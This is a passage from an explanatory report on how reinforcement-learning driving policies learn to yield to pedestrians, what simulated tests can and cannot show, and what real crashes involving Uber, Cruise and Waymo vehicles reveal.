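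Chang and colleagues tested the car on InterPlan, a set of difficult scenarios that includes jaywalkers, construction zones and dense traffic. They compared the car with one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists.

| Training | Official 80 scenarios | All 335 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, cyclists and pedestrians all learn | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| Only cars learn, with scripted pedestrians | 54.19 | 66.65 |

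The score on the 80 official scenarios rose a lot, as much as if about 11 of them had gone from complete failure to a perfect score. The score on the full set of 335 rose as much as if about 12 had done so. If the scores are simple averages, nearly all the improvement came from the official 80, which Chang and colleagues say contain more concentrated interactions with other road users.

This is good evidence that a car learns more from road users that react to it. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the pedestrians, because the second car also trained without cyclists. It also doesn't show whether the doubled penalty helped, since both cars had the same rewards. The InterPlan score covers much more than yielding, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the car stopped for more people. Chang and colleagues warn that conventions about right of way may not emerge if the reward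 doesn't include them.

### Adding a little human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues take a different approach, using a small amount of recorded human driving to steer self-play toward human habits. They first train a network to imitate the recordings. They then train the driving policy through self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions that the imitator would be unlikely to choose:

training loss = usual PPO loss + weight × difference from the imitator

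The car's reward is +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

The policies were tested in 10,000 recorded scenes where the other road users repeated their original movements. When trained without human examples, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. The rate fell to 0.7% with 30 minutes of examples and 0.6% with three hours. An imitation-based system trained on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

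The remaining collisions were also much milder. The share with a change in speed of more than 15 mph (24 km/h) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. With the lower collision rate, this cut such crashes from about 50 to about one per 10,000 scenes.

Much of the improvement probably came from slower driving. The car trained without examples finished its drives in an average of 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for the car trained with them. In the videos, the car trained with examples also kept larger gaps and yielded at intersections. A car that approaches a crosswalk at the speed a person would normally drive has more time to see someone and stop, even if its reward doesn't account for pedestrians.

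However, the car left the road more often with 30 minutes of examples (1.4% of scenes) than without any (0.6%). It still caused a collision in more than 2% of 200 especially difficult scenes. The collision rates cover all road users, so they don't show how much safer the method was for pedestrians.

Thirty minutes is only about 200 of the nine-second clips used in this research. If few of them show a driver yielding to a pedestrian, the car may learn to drive at a human-like speed without learning when to yield. *SPACeR* (2025) is guided by a much larger model of human driving, which could cover more of these rare encounters.

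### More training or clearer instructions?

The Tartu car may have yielded inconsistently because it trained too little. Gigaflow's cars mastered some difficult maneuvers only after 90 million to 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. The Tartu policy is also smaller, with about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. Sisask and colleagues list longer training and larger networks as one of two next steps.

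More training mainly makes a policy better at earning its reward. If the reward doesn't penalize passing just in front of a pedestrian without hitting her, the car may learn to time the pass more precisely. Repeating the Tartu crosswalk test after 50, 500 and 5,000 years of simulated driving would show whether yielding improves with more training.

The second approach is to give the car explicit rules or human examples. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalizing the car for driving past someone waiting to cross. Fu and colleagues' car had no yielding violations after training with traffic rules in its reward, so explicit rules can work when they are precise enough.

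Rules can also operate outside the policy. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid in which a rule-based planner drives, and the self-play policy takes over when the planner can't find an acceptable path. On a standard set of nuPlan tests, the hybrid scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, compared with 97.9 for the rules alone and 91.5 for the self-play policy alone, so almost all of the hybrid's safety came from the rules. The trucking company PlusAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a safety layer checks the paths that its self-play policy proposes, but doesn't discuss pedestrians.

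Human examples are most useful for teaching habits that are hard to write down, such as how early to slow for someone who hasn't decided whether to cross. They are a poor way to teach a car to yield, because a car that closely imitated the drivers in Fu and colleagues' recordings would also copy their failures to yield. A sensible design would use human examples for speed and spacing, and a carefully tested rule for when the car must let someone cross.

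## What can a simulated result show about a real crossing?

People use simulated results to support three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that one driving policy outperforms another in the simulator, that a policy has a particular flaw, and that a policy will yield safely on real roads.

Simulators are good for comparing policies because they can test every policy on identical crossings. For example, the hybrid driver of Li, Huang and colleagues clearly outperformed the rules alone on the same 1,000 crossings, though a different mix of crossings could change the ranking.

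Simulators are also good at finding possible flaws, but someone has to check what they find. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by their car in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The raw count reflected a real problem but overstated its frequency about sevenfold.

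A flaw that comes from the reward, such as driving around the end of a red-light line, could easily carry over to a real car, while one that comes from a quirk of the simulator may not. Either way, a simulated failure is a good reason to test the same situation on a track.

The claim that a policy is safe on the road is much harder to support. The simulator would have to reproduce everything that affects whether the car stops in time, and the tests would have to include each kind of crossing as often as it occurs on real streets. Researchers call the differences between simulator and road the sim-to-real gap.

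### What the car can see

Most of the policies described so far receive exact positions from the simulator. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a policy loses that information. Their policy drives from an overhead map of its surroundings. In CARLA, they first gave it a perfect map and direct control of the simulated car. They then replaced direct control with a realistic speed and steering controller, and finally the perfect map with one built from a single forward camera.

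| Map | Control | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Direct | 57% |
| Perfect | Realistic | 37% |
| From one camera | Realistic | 27% |

Each figure comes from 30 drives. The overall fall from 57% to 27% is unlikely to be due to chance in the test drives, but the last two figures differ by only three drives. The first figure also averages three separately trained policies, while the other two come from a single policy, so some of the gap could come from an unlucky training run.

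The camera map covers only about 20 meters ahead and is particularly poor at showing pedestrians. Huang and colleagues compared 200 camera maps with the perfect versions. The area marked as pedestrian on both maps was less than 1% of the area marked on at least one. This measure is harsh on small objects, since a person half a meter wide who appears half a meter out of place scores zero, even though a car could still brake for them. But pedestrians also often filled too few pixels to register properly. A policy that yields well with a perfect map could fail to yield to a pedestrian who is missing from the camera map.

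Better perception narrows the gap. In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train a policy that was given exact positions, then trained a second network to reproduce its driving from camera images. On a standard test that scores four seconds of driving in recorded scenes, the second network scored 94.8 out of 100 overall, only slightly below the first policy's 95.8.

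The collision-avoidance part of the score fell from 99.8 to 99.0, so the shortfall from a perfect score grew about fivefold, from 0.2 points to 1.0. Some of the increase may come from imperfect copying rather than from the cameras, and the score covers all road users, not only pedestrians. Still, a small drop in an average over many easy scenes can hide a large relative rise in the most serious failures.

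Harder test scenes reveal more of a driving policy's weaknesses. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* trained a policy in a simulated world of plain boxes, adapted its vision to real images, and tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic copies of recorded streets. The policy's driving score was 67.4 in the easy scenes and 21.6 in the extreme ones. Testing only the easy scenes would have missed this drop.

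### Delays and weak brakes

Part of the gap comes from vehicle control rather than vision. When Huang and colleagues switched to realistic control, the policy's success rate fell by 20 percentage points, even though it still had a perfect map. They attribute the drop mainly to a speed controller that lagged behind the policy's commands and to steering errors in sharp turns.

Small errors of this kind matter a great deal when a car stops for someone. At 54 km/h (15 m/s), every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 meters to the stopping distance. With braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 16.1 meters to stop once the brakes act. Suppose the real brakes are 10% weaker than the simulated ones. At the point where the car should have come to rest, it is still moving at

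√(15² − 2 × 6.3 × 16.1) ≈ 4.7 m/s

or 17 km/h. A policy that learned to stop just short of people would hit them.

The usual remedy is to vary the simulated car during training, so that the policy can't rely on one exact response. Sisask and colleagues multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress when moved from the training simulator to CARLA. If a policy can fail in a different simulator, a test in the one where it trained is weak evidence about a real car.

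Varying the conditions in training helps only within the range the designer chooses. The same researchers also varied the grip of the road, but even their most slippery surface allowed braking of 6.9 m/s². Their policy never brakes much harder than 4 m/s², so a slippery road never lengthened a straight stop in training. A wet road that allowed only 3.5 m/s² would lengthen it.

### Unfamiliar streets

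The Tartu policy also shows how a new street layout can affect a car's driving. It trained on a map of the city with 436 km of lanes and then drove on CARLA's maps, where it completed between 67% and 84% of each route on average. Gigaflow, which had trained on CARLA's maps, completed 97% to 99%. The Tartu car sometimes stopped partway through a tight turn even though it had room to finish, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unlike any in its training.

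Its pedestrian-collision figures were still about as low as Gigaflow's, partly because a car that gets stuck covers less ground and meets fewer pedestrians.

An unfamiliar layout doesn't always cause trouble. Mokhtari and Wagner's car did about as well at a new intersection, but it controlled only its speed. A policy that must also steer and navigate can make more kinds of mistakes. A simulated result can also understate real performance. Sisask and colleagues want to deploy their car in Tartu, where it may get around better than its poor completion rate on CARLA's maps suggests.

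### Pedestrians who repeat a recording

A simulator can replay the recorded movements of real pedestrians, but those pedestrians were responding to the car that was there at the time. Their replayed movements don't change when the simulated car drives differently.

A simulation that replays recorded pedestrians may score a policy lower for being careful, because those pedestrians don't react to the car. Suppose that in a recording, a human driver passed a crossing after 3 seconds, and a waiting woman stepped off the curb after 4 seconds because the road was clear. In the simulation, a more cautious policy replaces the driver, approaches more slowly, and is still 10 meters away when she steps out. A real pedestrian would have seen the car and might have waited, but the replayed woman walks in front of it.

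The mismatch can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *DriveZero* includes scores for the recorded human drives and for a rule-based planner in 272 difficult scenes from nuPlan. All traffic repeats its recording in one version of the test, while vehicles react to the car being tested in the other.

| Driver | Traffic repeats its recording | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 86.0 | 68.8 |
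| Rule-based planner | 65.1 | 75.2 |

The human driver only appears worse because the recorded drive can't adjust when the vehicles around it behave differently. A recorded pedestrian likewise can't adjust to a different car. Pedestrians repeat their recordings in both versions of this test, so neither version can show whether a person would have waited, hurried or turned back.

Replay can also remove a pedestrian. To keep people and vehicles from appearing in impossible positions while its policy trains, the Xiaomi team adds those who enter partway through a recording only if the car is within 5 meters of where the human driver was at that moment. But if the human drove at 50 km/h and the policy slows to 32 km/h, the car is 5 meters behind after one second, and it may never meet a person who would have entered the scene later. A policy that slows early could get less practice with pedestrians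 than one that drives as the human did.

For the version it runs on real vehicles, the team uses a different setup, in which copies of the policy control some of the other traffic. This brought little benefit on nuPlan. The team attributes that to the benchmark, whose traffic follows simple rules and doesn't reward more natural interaction. If that is right, an improvement that matters on the road can fail to show up in nuPlan results.

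Fu and colleagues reconstructed crossings from Shanghai recordings. Where a simulated pedestrian keeps to the recorded path, the result can't show how the real person would have responded to a car that braked sooner. Their further tests, on altered scenes and three public datasets, help check whether the policy works beyond the original recordings, but they can't show how those pedestrians would have responded either.

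Even simulated pedestrians that react may not behave realistically. CARLA's built-in walker, for example, reproduces only three of the ten crossing behaviors that Wang and colleagues at Aalto University collected from earlier research.

### How often people step out suddenly

Even a perfect simulator would give the wrong collision rate if it contained the wrong mix of crossings. Suppose policy A fails in 1% of ordinary crossings and 20% of sudden ones. Its overall failure rate is

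overall rate = share ordinary × 1% + share sudden × 20%

The rate is 10.5% if half of the tests are sudden crossings and about 1.02% if one in a thousand is. Neither number is the rate on real roads unless someone has measured how often people step out suddenly where the car will drive.

The mix can also decide which policy looks safer. Suppose policy B fails in 2% of ordinary crossings but only 5% of sudden ones.

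| Share of sudden crossings | Policy A fails | Policy B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| 6.25% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.02% | 2.00% |

Policy B does better than policy A on the even test but worse on a street where sudden crossings are rare. Policy B could still be the better choice if the collisions it avoids happen at higher speeds.

Developers have good reasons to use an unrealistic mix of situations. In *D'BEAST* (2026), a car learns to drive a 232-meter loop in CARLA, and a pedestrian crosses in 80% of the training episodes. If pedestrians crossed at a realistic frequency, the car would spend most of its training on empty roads. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes other vehicles more likely to do dangerous things, such as cutting in suddenly, and reports the results for normal and dangerous traffic separately.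 Separate reporting is the right choice because readers can then apply the frequencies that fit their own roads.

Crash rates in a simulator can differ greatly from those on real roads, even for human drivers. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people use a steering wheel to drive in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles. These drivers averaged 0.39 crashes per drive, slightly more than the learned policy's 0.31. People crash far less often than that on real roads. The comparison between people and the policy may be fair within the simulator, but the rates themselves come from an unusually cluttered road and, for the human drivers, from steering by a screen.

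Measuring how often each kind of crossing really happens takes a long time. If observers watched 10,000 crossings and counted ten sudden ones, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. This uncertainty hardly affects policy A's overall failure rate, because ordinary crossings cause nearly all of its failures. But if engineers cut its failure rate in ordinary crossings to 1 in 100,000, its overall rate could be anywhere from 0.011% to 0.038%, and most of that uncertainty would come from not knowing how often people step out suddenly. Good data about rare crossings therefore matters more for measuring a car's safety as the car gets safer in ordinary ones.

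### Do people agree with the simulator?

A simulator also needs a rule for deciding whether the car drove safely. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate simulated drives, some on an ordinary screen and some through a virtual-reality headset. The simulator used the common and very simple rule that a car passes if it stays in its lane.

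People generally agreed with the verdicts, and rated drives that passed as safer than drives that failed. Adding obstacles made the failed drives feel even less safe, but made no significant difference to the ones that passed. The headset also made little difference.

The rule can still miss obvious dangers. Birchler and colleagues give the example of a car that ran a red light but passed the test because it stayed in its lane.

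Human ratings also have weaknesses. Participants felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed, even though they couldn't steer and some of these drives still ended in a crash. They also rated each drive as passengers or onlookers, and a person on the crosswalk might rate a close pass very differently. Ratings can help researchers find bad pass/fail rules, but they can't replace measurements of speed and distance.

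### From the simulator to the test track

Developers can close the gap between simulation and road in steps, making one more part of the test real each time. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology*, set out such a sequence at Ohio State University:

1. The policy drives a mathematical model of the car in a simulated street.
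2. The real control computer drives the model, which introduces real signal delays.
3. A real car drives in an empty area while its computer receives sensor data from a virtual street. A real pedestrian can walk in a separate area, carrying a phone that transmits her movements to the same virtual street.
4. The car drives on public roads.

In the third step, the car has real brakes and tires and a real person decides when to walk, but a collision can happen only in the virtual street. A weakness is that the person can't react to the virtual car without some way to see it, so Chen and colleagues at Ohio State plan to add headsets.

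Researchers trained a deep Q-network to brake for two pedestrians walking back and forth on a crosswalk. The simulated car started at 54 km/h and stopped before the crosswalk in both of the first two steps. But the model of the car can become inaccurate at zero speed or under extreme commands, and an emergency stop involves both.

The learned policy didn't reach the third step. In *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Developing and Evaluating VRU Safety*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) judged it "not yet suitable for deployment on real vehicles" because it had no hard-coded safety rules and the test ground was too small. They used a conventional path-following controller on the real car instead. Developers may therefore be unwilling to put a policy in a real car even after it passes its simulated tests, and even when no pedestrians are nearby.

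On a test track, a soft dummy can take the pedestrian's place. Luo and colleagues' driving model, which learned by imitation, is a rare case of a model tested both in simulation and on a track. Retraining improved its results in both, which supports using the simulator to compare the two versions. But each version had only five track trials, too few to confirm the simulated percentages. The original model succeeded once, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The retrained model succeeded four times, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 28% to more than 99%.

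Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has tested automatic braking with pedestrian dummies since 2016. Its scenarios have included adults walking or running across the road and a child emerging from behind parked cars. The tests use real sensors and brakes, but manufacturers know the scenarios in advance and can tune a car to them. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles accepts simulation as part of the evidence for approval. Manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are accurate and suitable for the purpose, and approval still includes physical tests.

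### Learned policies near real pedestrians

Very few published tests have used a reinforcement-learning policy to drive a real vehicle near people. In the clearest example, Li, Wang and colleagues at Tianjin University trained an unmanned ground vehicle directly on campus roads. A human supervisor could take over at any moment, and training made the policy more likely to choose the supervisor's actions over the ones that had made a takeover necessary. Training took a little under three hours, with 100,000 decisions made at ten per second.

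At first the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the supervisor often took over. Takeovers became less frequent, then rose again about halfway through, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. By 80,000 decisions, the vehicle could complete its route without help. In later tests, it steered around one pedestrian during a left turn, and slowed and stopped for another who was crossing.

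The individual encounters that Li and colleagues describe show that a policy can learn to stop for a real person using real sensors. They provide almost no information about how reliably it does so, because the paper doesn't report how many pedestrians the vehicle met or how fast it was going. A single successful stop is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. It would take about 300 successful stops in a row to show that the rate is below 1%.

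Other tests on real vehicles involve either no pedestrians or no car. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a policy trained in simulation on a ground robot with low-cost sensors, which drove among pedestrians who behaved unlike any in its training. The result is encouraging for perception and prediction, but a robot needs far less room to stop than a car at street speed.

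| Learned policy | Real vehicle | What it encountered |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (Tianjin) | Unmanned ground vehicle on campus roads | Pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles |
| *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Ground robot | Pedestrians |
| Huang and colleagues | Full-size Ford van | A car to follow, obstacles and stop signs |
| Steinecker and colleagues | Two vehicles on a test track | Stationary obstacles |
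| Chen and colleagues (Ohio State) | None | Simulated pedestrians only |

Supervised driving on public roads would add real pedestrians, in the mix found on those roads, but its results need careful interpretation. A low number of takeovers can mean that the policy is good or that the supervisor is slow to intervene. When a supervisor brakes early, the test also doesn't show what the car would have done. Developers can partly correct for this by reconstructing each takeover in a simulator and letting the policy continue, although they must then guess how the pedestrian would have reacted.

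Testing rare events on the road is also slow. If a car meets 20 crossing pedestrians a day and one crossing in a thousand is sudden, it will meet a sudden one about every 50 days. A fleet of 100 cars would need about five months to meet 300 sudden crossings, and any failures would happen near real people. It is much safer to use the fleet to measure how often people step out suddenly, the simulator to estimate how often the car then fails, and a track with dummies to check those estimates.

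## What has happened when driverless cars met pedestrians on real roads?

Driverless taxis now encounter pedestrians every day in several American cities, with no supervisor in the car to brake early. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a supervisor in the car by June 2026. Its record covers driving with real sensors and brakes around real people, but it measures the whole system, of which a learned policy is only one part.

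### Where companies use reinforcement learning

Waymo gives one of the fuller public accounts of how driving software is trained and checked. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its software by RL in a simulator, with help from an AI "Critic" that evaluates the driving. A large model learns first, and a smaller model that fits in the car then learns to reproduce its behavior. A separate layer in the car checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. The layer itself uses AI and draws on RL techniques.

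Neither post gives the rewards Waymo uses in training, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much collision risk the training allows in order to save a second. That calculation is possible for Trumpp and colleagues' car.

Tesla upgraded the RL stage of training for version 14.3 of its Full Self-Driving software and added rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals, according to release notes reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*. The notes don't mention pedestrians. The software requires an attentive human driver, so the driver may be partly responsible when a drive ends without a collision.

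Zoox, another robotaxi company, advertised a job on a team that trains its driving models with expert data and large-scale RL (*Manager, RL Algorithms & Decoder*, 2026). Its advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* describes similar work on the paths its vehicles drive. These advertisements show what Zoox is developing, which may differ from what its cars run today. The British company Wayve started with RL. Its first demonstration was a car that learned to drive in a day with occasional corrections from a safety driver, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

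*World Engine* (2026) describes a system close to production in more technical detail. The researchers first trained a model to imitate more than 80,000 hours of recorded driving. They then found recorded scenes where the model failed, built variations of them in a simulator, and used RL to improve the model's driving in those variations. The reward covers safety, comfort and progress, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the original model so that it still handles ordinary driving.

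This extra training cut simulated collisions by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 scenarios. The car then drove 200 km on real roads without a supervisor having to take over. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one takeover every 67 km, so the road test adds little to the simulated evidence.

Even a complete crash record couldn't show how safe a company's learned policy would be without its safety layer. Suppose one policy proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 encounters, and its safety layer blocks 99% of those paths. A second policy proposes one once in a million encounters, but its safety layer blocks only 90%. Both cars would follow a dangerous path once in 10 million encounters, although the second policy proposes them a tenth as often. To show this difference, companies would have to publish how often their safety layers step in.

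### How often driverless cars injure pedestrians

Waymo compares its injury crashes on surface streets with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The figures below run through June 2026 and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
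| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, compared with one per 2.9 million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate is uncertain because it is based on only seven crashes. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 84% to 97%.

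The human figure is inexact because it starts from police reports, and Waymo raises it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit pedestrian crashes in these cities. Without the correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 63 pedestrian injury crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's reduction would be 89%. If we also use the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, the reduction is still about 77%.

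Waymo also adjusts the crash rate for human drivers to reflect where its cars drive, since dense neighborhoods have more crashes. It can't yet adjust for time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, and the company releases the crash data so others can repeat the calculation. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo had 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark. The newer total includes those miles, so the agreement between the two results is reassuring but not independent confirmation.

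Three other limits matter more for yielding. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the car drives as well as a careful person. The pedestrian count also gives a bruise the same weight as a broken pelvis. Finally, Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

The comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If a car cuts in front of a woman on a crosswalk and she falls while jumping back, her injury isn't counted. Police data on human drivers also omit such injuries, so the comparison is still fair, but it can't show how often either kind of driver makes a pedestrian give way.

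There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than average human drivers do, but it covers only one company's system and pools many versions of the software. If a new round of RL made the cars slightly worse around pedestrians, seven crashes over several years would be far too few to show it.

### A woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's actions in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

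| Time before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction | Nothing |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Held back braking for 1 second |
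| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the collision, the car was 74 meters from the point of impact and traveling at 72 km/h. It would have needed about 39 meters to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking.

The software failed to predict the woman's path correctly. It forecast each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that type of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

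The software also didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This serious omission doesn't fully explain the crash, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had consistently done so, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even without assigning her that goal.

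A hand-written rule then delayed the response. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. During that second the car covered about 19 meters. Full braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, that reduction lowers an average adult's risk of serious injury or death from about 80% to 14%.

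Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. With that limit, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h even if it had braked without the one-second wait. Both measures were intended to prevent harsh braking, but together they left the car almost unable to respond to a late detection.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety practices and found that the company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision.

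### People knocked into a driverless car's path

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. Techyes (2023) reported that the car dragged her 20 feet (6 meters) and that Cruise paused its operations nationwide.

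The first impact and the dragging are separate failures. A car may have almost no time to stop when a person is thrown into its path from another lane, but once it has stopped, it has all the time it needs. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped bumper, but it was a terrible response here because the system had not located the woman.

In two later crashes, another car hit a pedestrian before a Waymo was involved. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Two weeks earlier in Los Angeles, a driver hit and seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.

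A count of "crashes involving a Waymo" would include both crashes, although another driver hit the pedestrian first each time. Waymo's method counts the worst injury to anyone in a crash regardless of fault, so its record can include such crashes too. Both happened after the period the latest figures cover.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were waiting in the oncoming lane to reach a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, but the right side of its front end hit her. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor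 injuries.

Waymo said that the SUV was double-parked and that its car had performed as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The police said the child had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

The car was traveling well below the 25 mph limit at the crash site, but it had left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet (12 meters) and less than two seconds earlier. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. EVMagz reports that the agency wants to know whether the car was cautious enough given those conditions.

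That is the right question, because small differences in speed matter a great deal at this distance. Suppose the girl had come into view 6 meters ahead, and the car began braking firmly half a second later:

| Approach speed | Result |
|---|---|
| 27 km/h (17 mph) | hits her at about 19 km/h |
| 24 km/h (15 mph) | hits her at about 10 km/h |
| 14 km/h | stops with almost 3 meters left |

Luo and colleagues' simulated expert slows to the last of these speeds before passing a parked vehicle. The 6 meters is an assumption, since the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the car's speed at impact or when it detected the girl. If she had appeared only 2 meters ahead, none of these cars would have stopped in time.

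The NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and its website still listed the crash as under investigation in September 2026. Without knowing when the car detected the pedestrian, we can't tell whether it reacted slowly, approached too fast or did about as well as a car could at that speed.

### Failures to yield that leave no injury

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. Investigators documented Waymo cars driving past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem, but on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

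The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the new software was on all its cars. The fix therefore didn't eliminate the violations, but they may not have become more frequent per mile, since the later period covers almost a year.

Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so they don't affect its injury record. Similarly, the simulated Tartu car in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* hardly ever hit pedestrians but didn't stop at many crossings. A car has to stop for a school bus even if it sees no child, so one that waits for a pedestrian to appear will break the rule nearly every time.

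Close calls are also missing from injury statistics. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that a CNN investigation found Waymo's cars had had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Such individual accounts can identify a problem, but they can't establish how common close calls are or whether human drivers cause more of them. That would take a representative sample of crossings, and Waymo's sensors probably record most of the data needed.

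### Cars hit from behind while yielding

A car that yields can put its own passengers and the driver behind it at risk. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. The police cited the human driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

The risk of being hit from behind depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. Suppose two cars are traveling at 50 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 7 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 21 meters to avoid hitting it. If the car in front brakes at 3.5 m/s², a gap of 8 meters is enough. The gentler stop is 14 meters longer, so the car has to start braking about a second earlier. Slowing early for someone who might cross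 therefore protects the people behind as well as the pedestrian.

Waymo's cars had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected from human drivers, so any extra risk from sudden braking is smaller than the benefit of whatever else the cars do better. Rear-end crashes still made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, with about 13 for every pedestrian injury crash, compared with fewer than two for human drivers. That ratio could suggest that cautious braking shifts harm from pedestrians to people in cars. However, the published total doesn't show how many of the cars were yielding to a pedestrian rather than waiting at a light, or how often the Waymo was the vehicle behind.

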